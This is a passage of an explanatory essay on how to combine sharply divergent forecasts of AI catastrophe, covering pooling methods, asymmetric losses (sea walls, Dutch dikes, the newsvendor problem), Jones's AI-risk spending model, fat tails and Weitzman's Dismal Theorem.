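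The two methods also respond differently to very low forecasts. If the optimists went from 0.12% to 0.012%, the linear average would barely change, but the logarithmic one would fall from 1.7% to about 0.5%. This sensitivity is useful if the optimists have learned something that justifies the lower figure, but a serious weakness if they are overconfident. In the extreme case, a single forecast of zero makes the logarithmic average zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

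### Which average to use

The evidence on ordinary forecasting mildly favours logarithmic pooling. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on forecasts by 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions, and logarithmic pooling was more accurate than the ordinary average (linear pooling) or the median. It also did better on about 850 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, with a Brier score of 0.130 against 0.138 for linear pooling. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a larger improvement than switching from linear to logarithmic pooling.

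These results are only a rough guide to forecasts of AI catastrophe. They come from questions that resolved fairly soon and had many forecasters each. When every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the two methods usually differ by no more than about three percentage points, so a method's success on ordinary questions is limited evidence about a case where they differ by more than eight points.

There is also a theoretical argument against linear pooling. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) reports earlier work on people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. It explains that averaging their probabilities, with some weight on everyone's, can't in general match what they would conclude by following the ordinary rules for updating on evidence.

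Linear pooling is exactly right when an observer thinks that one of two accounts of the world is correct, doesn't know which, and accepts each camp's number as the right one if its account is correct. If the two accounts are equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or 10.06%. An observer who is 90% sure that the optimists have the right account should instead say about 2.1%.

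One of the flaws that Easwaran and colleagues find in linear pooling looks reasonable when an observer thinks one of two opposed forecasters is right. Suppose one person thinks each of two coins has a one-in-three chance of landing heads, another thinks two in three, and both think the tosses are independent. If an observer takes the linear average and then sees the first coin land heads, her probability of heads for the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9. Easwaran and colleagues object that this treats the tosses as connected, which neither person believes. But if she thinks one of the two people is right about both coins, the first toss is evidence that it's the one who said two in three.

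The choice between 10% and 1.7% therefore depends on what the observer thinks the disagreement is about. If the camps hold rival accounts and one is basically correct, the ordinary average of 10% is more suitable. This fits the debate fairly well, since *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* describe the next few decades very differently. Logarithmic pooling, which gives 1.7%, is better if the camps are making imperfect judgements within a shared account. Someone who calls 10% the neutral answer has already decided between these possibilities, perhaps without noticing.

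### When the best answer lies outside the range

Both averages always fall between the two forecasts, which can be a mistake. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% sure that a dose is correct, and an equally qualified colleague, asked for an independent opinion, is 96% sure. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague agrees. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead, which gives more than 99.8%, because it is very unlikely that both doctors separately made the same mistake.

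Multiplication needs an adjustment when people share a starting point, because otherwise it counts their common knowledge twice. Suppose two researchers both begin with a 5% probability of catastrophe. They go away, study different evidence and return with 20% each. The calculation, using a formula from Easwaran and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. The starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053.
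2. A probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, so each researcher has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75.
3. If the evidence is independent, both factors apply: 0.053 × 4.75 × 4.75 ≈ 1.19.
4. Odds of 1.19 correspond to a probability of about 54%.

Either kind of average would leave them at 20%, as though the second researcher had found nothing. That answer would be correct if both had read the same report, because there would be only one piece of evidence. So before combining two forecasts, an observer needs to know where each forecaster started and how much of their evidence overlaps.

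The same formula gives some surprising results for the AI camps. The table assumes that both camps started from the same probability and then found entirely separate evidence that took them to 20% and 0.12%.

| Shared starting point | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.38% | 7.3% |

The lower the starting point, the higher the combined answer. If the starting point is 50%, both camps' forecasts are moves towards safety, so the combined result is lower than either. If it is 0.38%, the pessimists must have found very strong evidence of danger to reach 20%, while the optimists needed only weak evidence of safety to reach 0.12%. Logarithmic pooling agrees with this method only if the starting point is 1.7%.

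None of these figures is a serious estimate of the risk, because the camps start from different points and share much of their evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes settle disagreements between experts by multiplying odds, which in effect adds one person's evidence to another's. With AI, the layperson would first have to work out which evidence the experts share, which requires reading their reasons as well as their numbers.

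### Why averaging works better for quantities

Averaging has a good reputation largely because it works well for quantities such as prices, distances and dates. Yaniv (2012) explains this by treating an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. When people average their estimates, the random errors tend to cancel because some are too high and others too low, but any bias that everyone shares remains.

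In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) call it "bracketing" when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and two people guess 90 and 120. Their errors are 10 and 20, an average of 15. The average of their guesses is 105, which is off by only 5. Larrick and Soll found that many people wrongly believe an averaged estimate is only as accurate as the average individual estimate.

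The improvement disappears when the forecasts don't bracket the outcome. The tournament's two median forecasts for the price of green hydrogen, $4.50 and $3.50, were both far below the actual $7.50. Their average of $4.00 was off by $3.50, exactly the average of their separate errors. Averaging was no worse than choosing a group at random, but it couldn't correct the underestimate both groups had made.

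Some AI forecasts are numbers that could fall on either side of the truth, such as the two camps' dates of 2045 and 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future. If it happened in 2100, the pessimist would be wrong by 55 years and the optimist by 350, an average error of about 203 years. Averaging would help here because the midpoint of the two dates would be wrong by about 148 years, although the pessimist would still be closer.

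Two probabilities can never bracket the outcome of a single yes-or-no event, because the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and both 20% and 0.12% lie between those values. If there is no catastrophe, both forecasts were too high and 0.12% was better, while if there is one, both were too low and 20% was better. So the midpoint can't beat the better camp, but it protects against backing the worse one. Its squared error, the measure used in the Brier score, is also lower than the average error from choosing a camp at random. With no catastrophe, for instance, the two camps' squared errors are 0.04 and almost zero, an average of 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the midpoint.

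With repeated events, we can test whether averaging works. If one forecaster gives a 55% chance of rain on each of a hundred similar days, another gives 45%, and it rains on fifty of them, the average was more accurate than either forecast. The next seventy-five years will happen only once, so we can't test averaged forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, and the case for averaging them has to rest on the arguments about peers and evidence.

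### How a midpoint rewards exaggeration

Forecasters who know that their audience will split the difference have a reason to overstate their views. A pessimist who believes 20% but says 90% raises the linear midpoint from about 10% to about 45%. The optimists can do little to offset this, since even a forecast of zero would lower the midpoint only to 45%.

Logarithmic pooling changes who gains most from exaggerating. A pessimist who says 90% raises the result from 1.7% to about 9%, but an optimist who says one in a million lowers it to 0.05% when the pessimist honestly says 20%. Linear pooling therefore mostly rewards exaggerating the risk, while logarithmic pooling also strongly rewards claiming to be almost certain that nothing will happen. This matters even if both sides are honest, because audiences tend to hear the boldest speakers, who may sincerely believe what they say.

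The median is much harder to manipulate. Suppose five people think the risk is 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 30%. The median is 5%, and it stays at 5% if the person at 20% says 90% instead. She could change it by giving a number below 5%, but that would move the result away from her own view. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that nobody can gain by misreporting under the median if each person has a preferred value and likes results less the further they are from it on either side. He also showed that the other rules with this property are versions of the median with some fixed values added to the list.

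Taking the median doesn't help much when there are only two camps, because the median of two numbers is normally their midpoint, which again rewards exaggeration. Moulin's result leaves a way to treat two people equally, stay within the range of their forecasts and remove that reward. The observer fixes a third number in advance and takes the middle one of the three. If the third number is 5%, the result is 5% whenever one camp's forecast is above 5% and the other's is below. But then the observer's own number determines the result, and the camps' forecasts matter only because they fall on opposite sides of it.

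A larger group makes the median useful again, provided the organiser chooses its members fairly. Exaggeration by members has little effect on the median, but the organiser can still move it by inviting more people from one side.

### Why a middling probability doesn't mean a middling future

Averaging two thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees gives 70 degrees, which may well be the temperature. In Elga's horse race, by contrast, two equally good judges disagree about whether Horse A or Horse B won. Each should give Horse A a 50% chance of having won, rather than conclude that the race was a dead heat.

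Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like the race, because equal chances of disaster and success don't make a mediocre future likely. If an operation will either cure or kill a patient, her family would be wrong to plan for a partial recovery.

Combining opposed forecasts can raise the probability assigned to a middling future, but only under particular conditions. Easwaran and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, which could stand for disaster, a mediocre future and great success. One person gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the other gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the probabilities, known as linear pooling, gives each possibility 1/3. Multiplying them and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 30%, 40% and 30%, making the mediocre future the most likely. This makes sense if each person has separate evidence against one of the extremes, though the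 combined forecast still gives disaster a 30% chance.

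## How unequal losses separate the best decision from the middle forecast

The last step in the argument for the middle is to choose a policy based on the forecast. An observer could give both camps equal weight, average their forecasts correctly and still choose badly by picking the policy that suits the average. This is a particular danger when an error in one direction does more harm than an equally large error in the other, which economists call asymmetric loss.

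### Three sea walls

A coastal town has to decide how high to build a sea wall. One forecaster says the sea will rise 0.2 metres and another, equally credible, says 2.0 metres. The town is sure that one of them is exactly right. It can build the wall 0.2 metres high, 2.0 metres high, or halfway between, at 1.1 metres.

The best wall depends on what the town loses when it builds too low or too high. Suppose first that the loss is the square of the error. The 1.1 metre wall is off by 0.9 metres whoever is right, so its loss is 0.81. Each of the other walls is equally likely to be exactly right or off by 1.8 metres, so its expected loss is 1.62. The midpoint is best because squaring makes one large error worse than two errors half its size.

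The table shows the expected loss for each wall under this assumption and three others.

| What the town loses | 0.2 m wall | 1.1 m wall | 2.0 m wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the error | 1.62 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 1 for each metre too high or too low | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 for each metre too high, 9 for each metre too low | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 for each metre of wall, plus 10 if the sea comes over it | 5.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

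When building a metre too high causes the same loss as building a metre too low, all three walls tie. When building too low causes nine times the loss, the highest wall is best by a wide margin. The bottom row is for a town that loses everything if any water gets in. The halfway wall is the worst of the three for that town, because it lets water in under the same circumstances as the lowest wall and costs 0.9 more to build.

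In that last case, the halfway wall of 1.1 metres is never the best choice, whatever weights the forecasters are given. If the chance of the higher rise is p, the expected cost is 0.2 + 10p for the lowest wall, 1.1 + 10p for the halfway wall and 2.0 for the highest. The town should build the highest wall if p is above 18% and the lowest if it is below.

In every row, the town gives each forecast a 50% chance, which is what linear pooling recommends when one of two rival accounts is right. Averaging beliefs this way can be right, and the town goes wrong only if it then averages actions too, by building the average of the two forecasters' walls.

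### The quantile rule

The sea-wall example is slightly biased against the middle, because it allows no rise between 0.2 and 2.0 metres. Suppose instead that every rise from 0 to 2 metres is equally likely, and that each metre too little still means a loss of 9 units and each metre too much a loss of 1. Raising the wall by a centimetre saves 0.09 units if the sea rises past the added height and wastes 0.01 if it doesn't, so the town should keep raising the wall as long as the sea has more than a one-in-ten chance of getting that high. That chance falls to one in ten at 1.8 metres. A wall of that height has an expected loss of 0.9 units, compared with 2.5 for a wall at the midpoint of 1.0 metre.

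The same reasoning works for any pair of costs. Let *a* be the cost of each unit too little, *b* the cost of each unit too much, and *F* the probability that the sea stays below the top of the wall. The town should keep building until the expected saving from a little more wall equals the expected waste:

a × (1 − F) = b × F, so F = a / (a + b)

With costs of 9 and 1, F is 90%. The 90% quantile is the height that the sea has a 90% chance of staying below. Under this quantile rule, the best choice is the quantile equal to the cost of too little divided by the sum of both costs.

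When the two costs are equal, the rule gives the 50% quantile, which is the median. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that any median is then equally good. The three walls tied at 0.9 because, with two equally likely rises, every height between them is a median. Under squared error the best choice is the mean, which was 1.1 metres in the first example.

Shopkeepers face the same choice when they stock goods that won't keep. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, traces this "newsvendor" problem to an 1888 paper on banking by Francis Edgeworth and its general form to work by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues in 1951. Suppose a café buys sandwiches for $2, sells them for $10 and throws away any that are left. Each missed sale loses $8 of profit and each leftover sandwich wastes $2, so the café should stock enough to meet demand on 80% of days. If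 the sandwiches cost $8 instead, it should stock only enough to meet demand on 20% of days. The rule can favour doing less than the middle forecast suggests, so it isn't a general argument for caution.

People tend to adjust too little for unequal losses. In experiments published in 2000, Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon had volunteers play the newsvendor. They ordered too few of the profitable goods and too many of the unprofitable ones, so their orders were too close to average demand. The experiments involved no disagreement between experts, which suggests that people don't favour the middle only to settle disagreements.

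Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, objected that standard forecasting theory measured errors by their squares, although the real costs of error in business and economics are often lopsided. He suggested adding a constant to the forecast. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that the right amount to add depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the rise in sea level follows a bell curve around 1.1 metres, and each metre by which a sea wall is too low costs nine times as much as each metre by which it is too high. The best wall is about 1.5 metres high if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, and about 1.9 metres high if it is 0.6 metres.

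The middle forecast is 1.1 metres in both cases, so a town that builds to the middle would build the same wall however unsure it was. When building too low would do more harm than building too high, a wider spread of credible forecasts is a reason to build higher. Someone who splits the difference discards the spread, which is information they need to make the decision.

If the forecaster adds a safety margin of 40 centimetres and the engineer, not knowing this, adds another 40, the town pays for the same caution twice. It is usually better for forecasters to give their honest probabilities and leave the margin to whoever is deciding the wall's height.

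Gneiting goes further and argues that asking for someone's best single forecast makes little sense unless they know how their errors will count. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the price was generated and predicted its true average each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The first did better on squared error, scoring 5.07 against 7.61 (lower is better), but the second did very slightly better on absolute error, scoring 0.96 against 0.97. The argument for the middle has the same problem, because nobody has said how errors in its "best estimate" should count.

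### How the Dutch chose the height of their dikes

On 1 February 1953 a storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a commission to prevent another such disaster, and the commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, instead looked for the height that would minimise the cost of building plus the expected cost of all future floods.

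He assumed that a flood higher than the dike would destroy everything behind it, as in the bottom row of the sea-wall table. But he didn't have just two possible sea levels to consider. Tide records showed no practical upper limit, only that higher floods were rarer, with the yearly chance halving for roughly every 25 centimetres. Each extra metre of dike therefore cost about the same as the one before but prevented fewer floods, and at some point it stopped being worth building. In the simplest version of his model, the best amount to add is

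X = (1/α) × ln(100 p₀Vα / δk)

Here X is the extra height in metres, p₀ is the current yearly chance of a flood, V is the value of everything behind the dike, k is the cost of each extra metre, δ is the interest rate in per cent, and α measures how quickly floods become rarer as the dike gets higher. A fuller version allowed for economic growth and for the dikes sinking by about 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea.

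Because of the logarithm, doubling the value at stake adds only about 27 centimetres to the height, using van Dantzig's cautious value for α. This was useful because he couldn't put a defensible price on human lives or on the chaos after a flood. He doubled V to cover them and wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the multiplier.

Several other numbers were also poorly known. For each, van Dantzig used the value at the dangerous end of the plausible range rather than the middle, so that the dikes would be high enough even in the worst realistic case. Using the worst value for every number gave a height of 6.73 metres, which he thought rather pessimistic. He settled on about 6 metres as sufficiently safe, compared with an existing height of 4.25 metres.

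Kind (2014) reports in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that this work led to a standard for Central Holland, the richest and most populous area, that allowed a flood only once in 10,000 years on average. Half a century later, a second commission recommended making standards throughout the country at least ten times stricter. Kind's own calculations supported stricter standards along the Rhine and the Meuse but not the nationwide increase, and many of the existing standards on the coast looked relatively high. Weighing the losses doesn't always justify a higher dike, even in a country where a flood can kill thousands of people.

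The stakes can also change while the probability stays the same. Van Dantzig's solution returned the chance of flooding to the same level after each round of building. Eijgenraam corrected this in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, because a flood does more damage as the land behind the dike becomes richer. The expected yearly loss should stay within fixed limits, so the tolerable chance of a flood has to fall as wealth grows. The Delta Programme, the national flood-protection plan, now aims to keep everyone's yearly chance of drowning below 1 in 100,000, with stricter standards where a flood would do great damage or kill many people.

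### When the choice is yes or no

Some precautions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a government requires a licence to train a powerful AI system. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) sets out a simple model that weather forecasters use for such choices. Suppose a farmer can spend $100 on covers that would save a $1,000 crop from frost. Without them, the expected loss is $1,000 multiplied by the probability of frost, so the farmer should buy the covers if that probability is above 10%.

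This is the action threshold, and it equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. A less effective precaution has a higher threshold. If the covers would save only half the crop, they would avert a loss of $500, and the farmer should buy them only if the chance of frost is above 20%.

The table applies the rule to the two AI camps' forecasts and to the linear and logarithmic averages of them.

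| Action threshold | Optimists (0.12%) | Logarithmic average (1.7%) | Linear average (10.06%) | Pessimists (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 1% | Wait | Act | Act | Act |
| 5% | Wait | Wait | Act | Act |
| 15% | Wait | Wait | Wait | Act |
| 30% | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

If a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would avert, the threshold for acting is 0.1%, and even a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.12% should act. If the threshold is 30%, even the pessimists should wait. In both cases the camps can agree on what to do while disagreeing about the forecast. The choice of average matters when the threshold is between 1.7% and 10%. At 5%, for example, someone who uses the linear average should act and someone who uses the logarithmic average should wait, although both give the camps equal weight.

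Taking half of a precaution is seldom the best choice. Suppose the farmer covers half the field, which costs $50 and saves half the crop. If the chance of frost is 20%, the expected cost is $100 for covering the whole field, $150 for half and $200 for none. If the chance is 5%, the costs are $100, $75 and $50. Covering half is never the cheapest choice, because each half of the field has the same threshold as the whole. It could be the best choice if one half held strawberries and the other held grass, since the two halves would then have different thresholds.

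For the largest AI decisions, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable as well as how likely disaster is. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask whether a planner acting for everyone's benefit should develop AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might immediately wipe out humanity. In their baseline case, the planner should go ahead only if the risk is below 0.28%. The economist Charles Jones considers a similar problem with growth of 10% a year in his 2025 slides. He finds that the tolerable risk is 33% under one common assumption about how people value extra income, but 2% or less if they value it less as they get richer. The latter limit rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates. The optimists' forecast of 0.12% is below all these limits, but the pessimists' 20% is above some and below others, so agreeing on a probability wouldn't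 settle whether to go ahead.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A budget can be set at any amount, just as a dike can be built to any height, whereas a frost cover is either used or not. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and calculates what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction.

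He starts from the value that American government agencies put on preventing a death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The full model needs more assumptions. In the baseline case:

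- The risk of extinction is 1% without any spending, and it comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varies the assumptions one at a time, the best level of spending stays above 5% of GDP. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million. It rises to 29.5% if the country also cares about one future generation as large as the present one.

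The least certain assumption is that money would buy safety at anything like this rate. Nobody has tried spending a tenth of a country's income on AI safety, and Jones ends his slides by asking which measures would work. He is more confident that present spending is too low. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he suggested spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but said he couldn't give an exact figure. Growiec and Prettner, using a different model, find that removing even a risk of about 1% would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year.

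The probability of extinction matters a great deal at the low end of the range and much less at the high end. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend, s, for a starting risk r is the solution of

e^(6.93s) = 423 × r × (1 − s)²

As spending rises, the left side grows because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and the right side shrinks because people miss each dollar more when they have fewer left. If r is below about 0.24%, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones reports the results for 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and solving the equation gives the others.

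| Risk without spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (optimists) | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 1.7% (logarithmic average) | 21% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10.06% (linear average) | 40% |
| 20% (pessimists) | 46% |

Neither camp has proposed these budgets, and Jones's model is about extinction within roughly a decade, whereas the camps' forecasts run to 2100 and include a lasting collapse. But the table does show that a compromise depends on what is averaged. The optimists would spend nothing and the pessimists 46%, so the halfway budget is 23%. Averaging the probabilities first and then finding the best budget gives 40%. The halfway budget is close to the 21% that is best under the logarithmic average, but only by coincidence.

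The compromise does less harm here than it did with the sea wall. If the risk is 10.06%, spending 23% of GDP is far better than spending nothing, because the first dollars do the most good, but it is still worse than spending the pessimists' 46%. Judging from the table, further research would probably help most at the low end of the risk range. Finding out whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% would change the best budget by nearly sixteen percentage points, compared with about six for finding out whether it is 10% or 20%.

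Jones also allows for his uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It is zero in about a third of them, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

Jones's 8.1% is the average of the best budgets from separate runs, each for a country that knows exactly how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real country has to choose one budget without knowing which run is closest to the truth. If it weighs all the possibilities in Jones's ranges before choosing, its best budget is a little over 10% of GDP.

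## Fat tails and the problem of tiny probabilities

A frost can at worst destroy the whole crop, so the farmer knows the most she can lose. For some disasters, nobody knows how bad the worst case is. Two forecasters may agree about ordinary accidents but disagree enormously about extreme ones. The average of their forecasts may then surprise people who split the difference.

### Thin and fat tails

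The tail of a distribution is the part covering extreme outcomes. Women's heights have a thin tail. Some women are six feet tall, very few are seven, and nobody has ever been twenty. Earthquakes have a fat tail. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* gives the example of the March 2011 earthquake in Japan, which was six times larger than any previously measured there. It would have been as surprising as a 20-foot woman if earthquakes varied as little as heights do.

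Suppose two people forecast the damage from a new technology, in billions of dollars. The optimist puts the probability of damage above x at e^(−x), where e is about 2.718, so each extra $1 billion cuts the probability by nearly two-thirds. The pessimist puts it at 1/x², so doubling the damage only divides the probability by four. The table shows both forecasts and their averages.

| Damage above | Optimist, e^(−x) | Pessimist, 1/x² | Linear average | Logarithmic average |
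|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 13.5% | 25% | 19.3% | 18.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.67% | 4% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.0045% | 1% | 0.502% | 0.068% |
| $20 billion | 0.0000002% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.0002% |

At $10 billion, the linear average is almost exactly half the pessimist's figure, and it would hardly change if the optimist said one in a trillion instead of one in 22,000. So under linear pooling, the pessimist's figure largely sets the tail probability, and the optimist can at most halve it. Likewise, the linear average of the AI camps' headline figures is 10.06%, barely more than half the pessimists' 20%.

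Logarithmic pooling, which averages the odds geometrically, produces a thin tail. For large x the pooled probability is close to e^(−x/2)/x, which falls much faster than 1/x². The linear and logarithmic averages nearly agree at $2 billion, but at $20 billion the linear average is about 550 times larger. Including one confident optimist is enough to thin the tail, however many pessimists are in the pool.

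Linear pooling has the opposite weakness. An observer who is 99% sure the optimist is right should still give damage above $20 billion a probability of about 0.0025%, almost all of it from the 1% weight she gives the pessimist. This is correct if the pessimist has a 1% chance of being right. But it also means that anyone with a frightening enough theory can determine the far end of the forecast, unless the observer dismisses the theory completely.

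### The same effect in discount rates

Economists compare future money with present money using a discount rate, which works like interest in reverse. At a rate of 4%, $104 next year is worth $100 today. Economists disagree about which rate to use for the distant future. If some favor 1% and others 7%, the obvious compromise is 4%.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging the discount factors, meaning the present value of one future dollar at each rate, rather than the rates themselves. For a benefit of $1 million in 200 years, with interest compounding continuously, the calculation goes like this:

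1. At 1%, the benefit is worth about $135,000 today.
2. At 7%, it is worth 83 cents.
3. If the two rates are equally likely, the average present value is about $67,700.
4. The single rate that gives $67,700 is about 1.35%.

Discounted at the midpoint rate of 4%, the benefit would be worth only $335, roughly 1/200 of the average of its values at 1% and 7%. The value at 7% is almost zero, so the average is about half the value at 1%. Over 200 years, halving the value is equivalent to adding only about 0.35 percentage points to the 1% rate. Over ten years, the effective rate would be about 3.6%, close to the midpoint, but it falls towards 1% as the horizon lengthens.

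In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied the idea to a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if each believes in a constant discount rate, their disagreement about its value makes the effective rate fall significantly over time. Britain, France, Norway and Denmark have since recommended falling rates for long-term projects.

The economist Christian Gollier raised the main objection by doing the calculation in the other direction. Over 200 years, $1 grows to about $7.39 at 1% and to $1.2 million at 7%. The average is about $601,000, which corresponds to a rate of 6.65%. The same rates and weights now give an answer close to the higher rate, so a project would have to earn far more to be worthwhile.

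Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both methods had left out how much an extra dollar would matter to the people who received it. In a simple version of their model, where each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, people after two centuries at 7% would consume about 163,000 times as much as people after two centuries at 1%, so an extra dollar would matter 163,000 times less to them. Once the calculation allows for this, both methods give 1.35%. In other versions the figure can differ, but the two methods still agree and the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

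The result requires lasting uncertainty about rates. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) finds that the distant future should be discounted at a lower rate when interest rates are both uncertain and persistent. If rates always returned quickly to a known average, the two economists' forecasts wouldn't differ so much over time.

Choosing 4% is the same sort of mistake as building the halfway sea wall, because it averages the recommendations instead of their consequences. Gollier's objection also applies beyond discounting. Giving two views equal weight can lead to opposite answers unless we specify how much a gain or loss would matter if each view were correct.

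### The Dismal Theorem

Expected harm can even be infinite when large disasters do disproportionate harm. Suppose the harm from the new technology rises with the square of the damage, perhaps because society can repair a small loss but not a large one. Damage of $100 billion is then 100 times as harmful as damage of $10 billion, and the pessimist thinks damage is 100 times less likely to exceed $100 billion than to exceed $10 billion. Damage between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore adds as much to the expected harm as damage between $1 billion and $10 billion. Each later tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total has no limit.

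Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that economists could face this problem even if they began with a thin-tailed forecast. He called the result the Dismal Theorem. In its simplest form, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Future consumption is uncertain. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
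2. People estimate the width from a limited number of observations. These can make a very wide curve look unlikely, but they can't rule it out.
3. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve called Student's t. It looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, so the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. More observations raise the power, but no finite number makes the tail thin.
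4. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. On a common assumption, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, so its value rises exponentially with the number of halvings.
5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

Taken literally, this would mean giving up almost everything today to secure a little more for the future. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and linked it to how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Under the theorem, the expected value in the fifth step rises without limit as the value placed on survival rises.

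The effect is large even with modest numbers. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life and λ the value of survival, in years of consumption per person. Using the assumption in step 4, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk completely is

share = pλ / (1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's example, the risk is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, which makes the share about 83%. With a λ of 100, roughly what studies of individual risk-taking imply, the share would be 33%. Economists have some evidence about what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, but hardly any about what a civilisation should pay to reduce its own.

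### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economic modelling of climate change, accepted that extreme events need careful study but thought the theorem relied on very strong assumptions. He identified two of them in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

The first assumption is that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines that society could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. On this assumption, society should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a hit is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) take the same view of human extinction in *Policymaking for Posterity*.

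The second assumption is that the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus tested this on the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, measuring how quickly falls in output per person become rarer as they get larger. If each halving of output makes an extra unit four times as valuable, the expected value of that unit stays finite as long as each halving also makes the fall more than four times rarer. This corresponds to a power-law exponent above 2. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and he concluded that the tail wasn't fat enough for the theorem.

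His evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate was 2.36, give or take 0.75, so the true value could easily be below 2. The records also contain no disaster that ended a country's economy for good, let alone the world's. Weitzman's argument is about events outside past experience, so a survey of past events can do little to answer it.

Nordhaus's stronger point about policy is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't compare any actions. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, their size wouldn't affect what anyone should do. He suggests a test, which he illustrates with a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners first ignore any earthquake rarer than once in 100 years and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. Then they repeat the analysis with earthquakes that come once in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and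 so on. If the distance settles down, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the tail dominates and there is no best distance.

Nordhaus also argues that evidence can cap the losses. He uses ice-core records to set an upper limit of about 12 °C on the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide, which makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that the expected loss is still large and depends heavily on where the cap is.

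The cap on damage matters more the faster harm grows with damage. Under the pessimist's forecast for the new technology, if harm rises as the square of the damage, a cap of $100 billion gives an expected harm of about 10 units, and raising the cap to $10 trillion only roughly doubles it, to about 19. If harm rises as the cube, the same change takes expected harm from about 300 units to 30,000. A rough guess at the cap is therefore good enough in the first case, but in the second the cap more or less determines the answer, so someone has to defend the choice.

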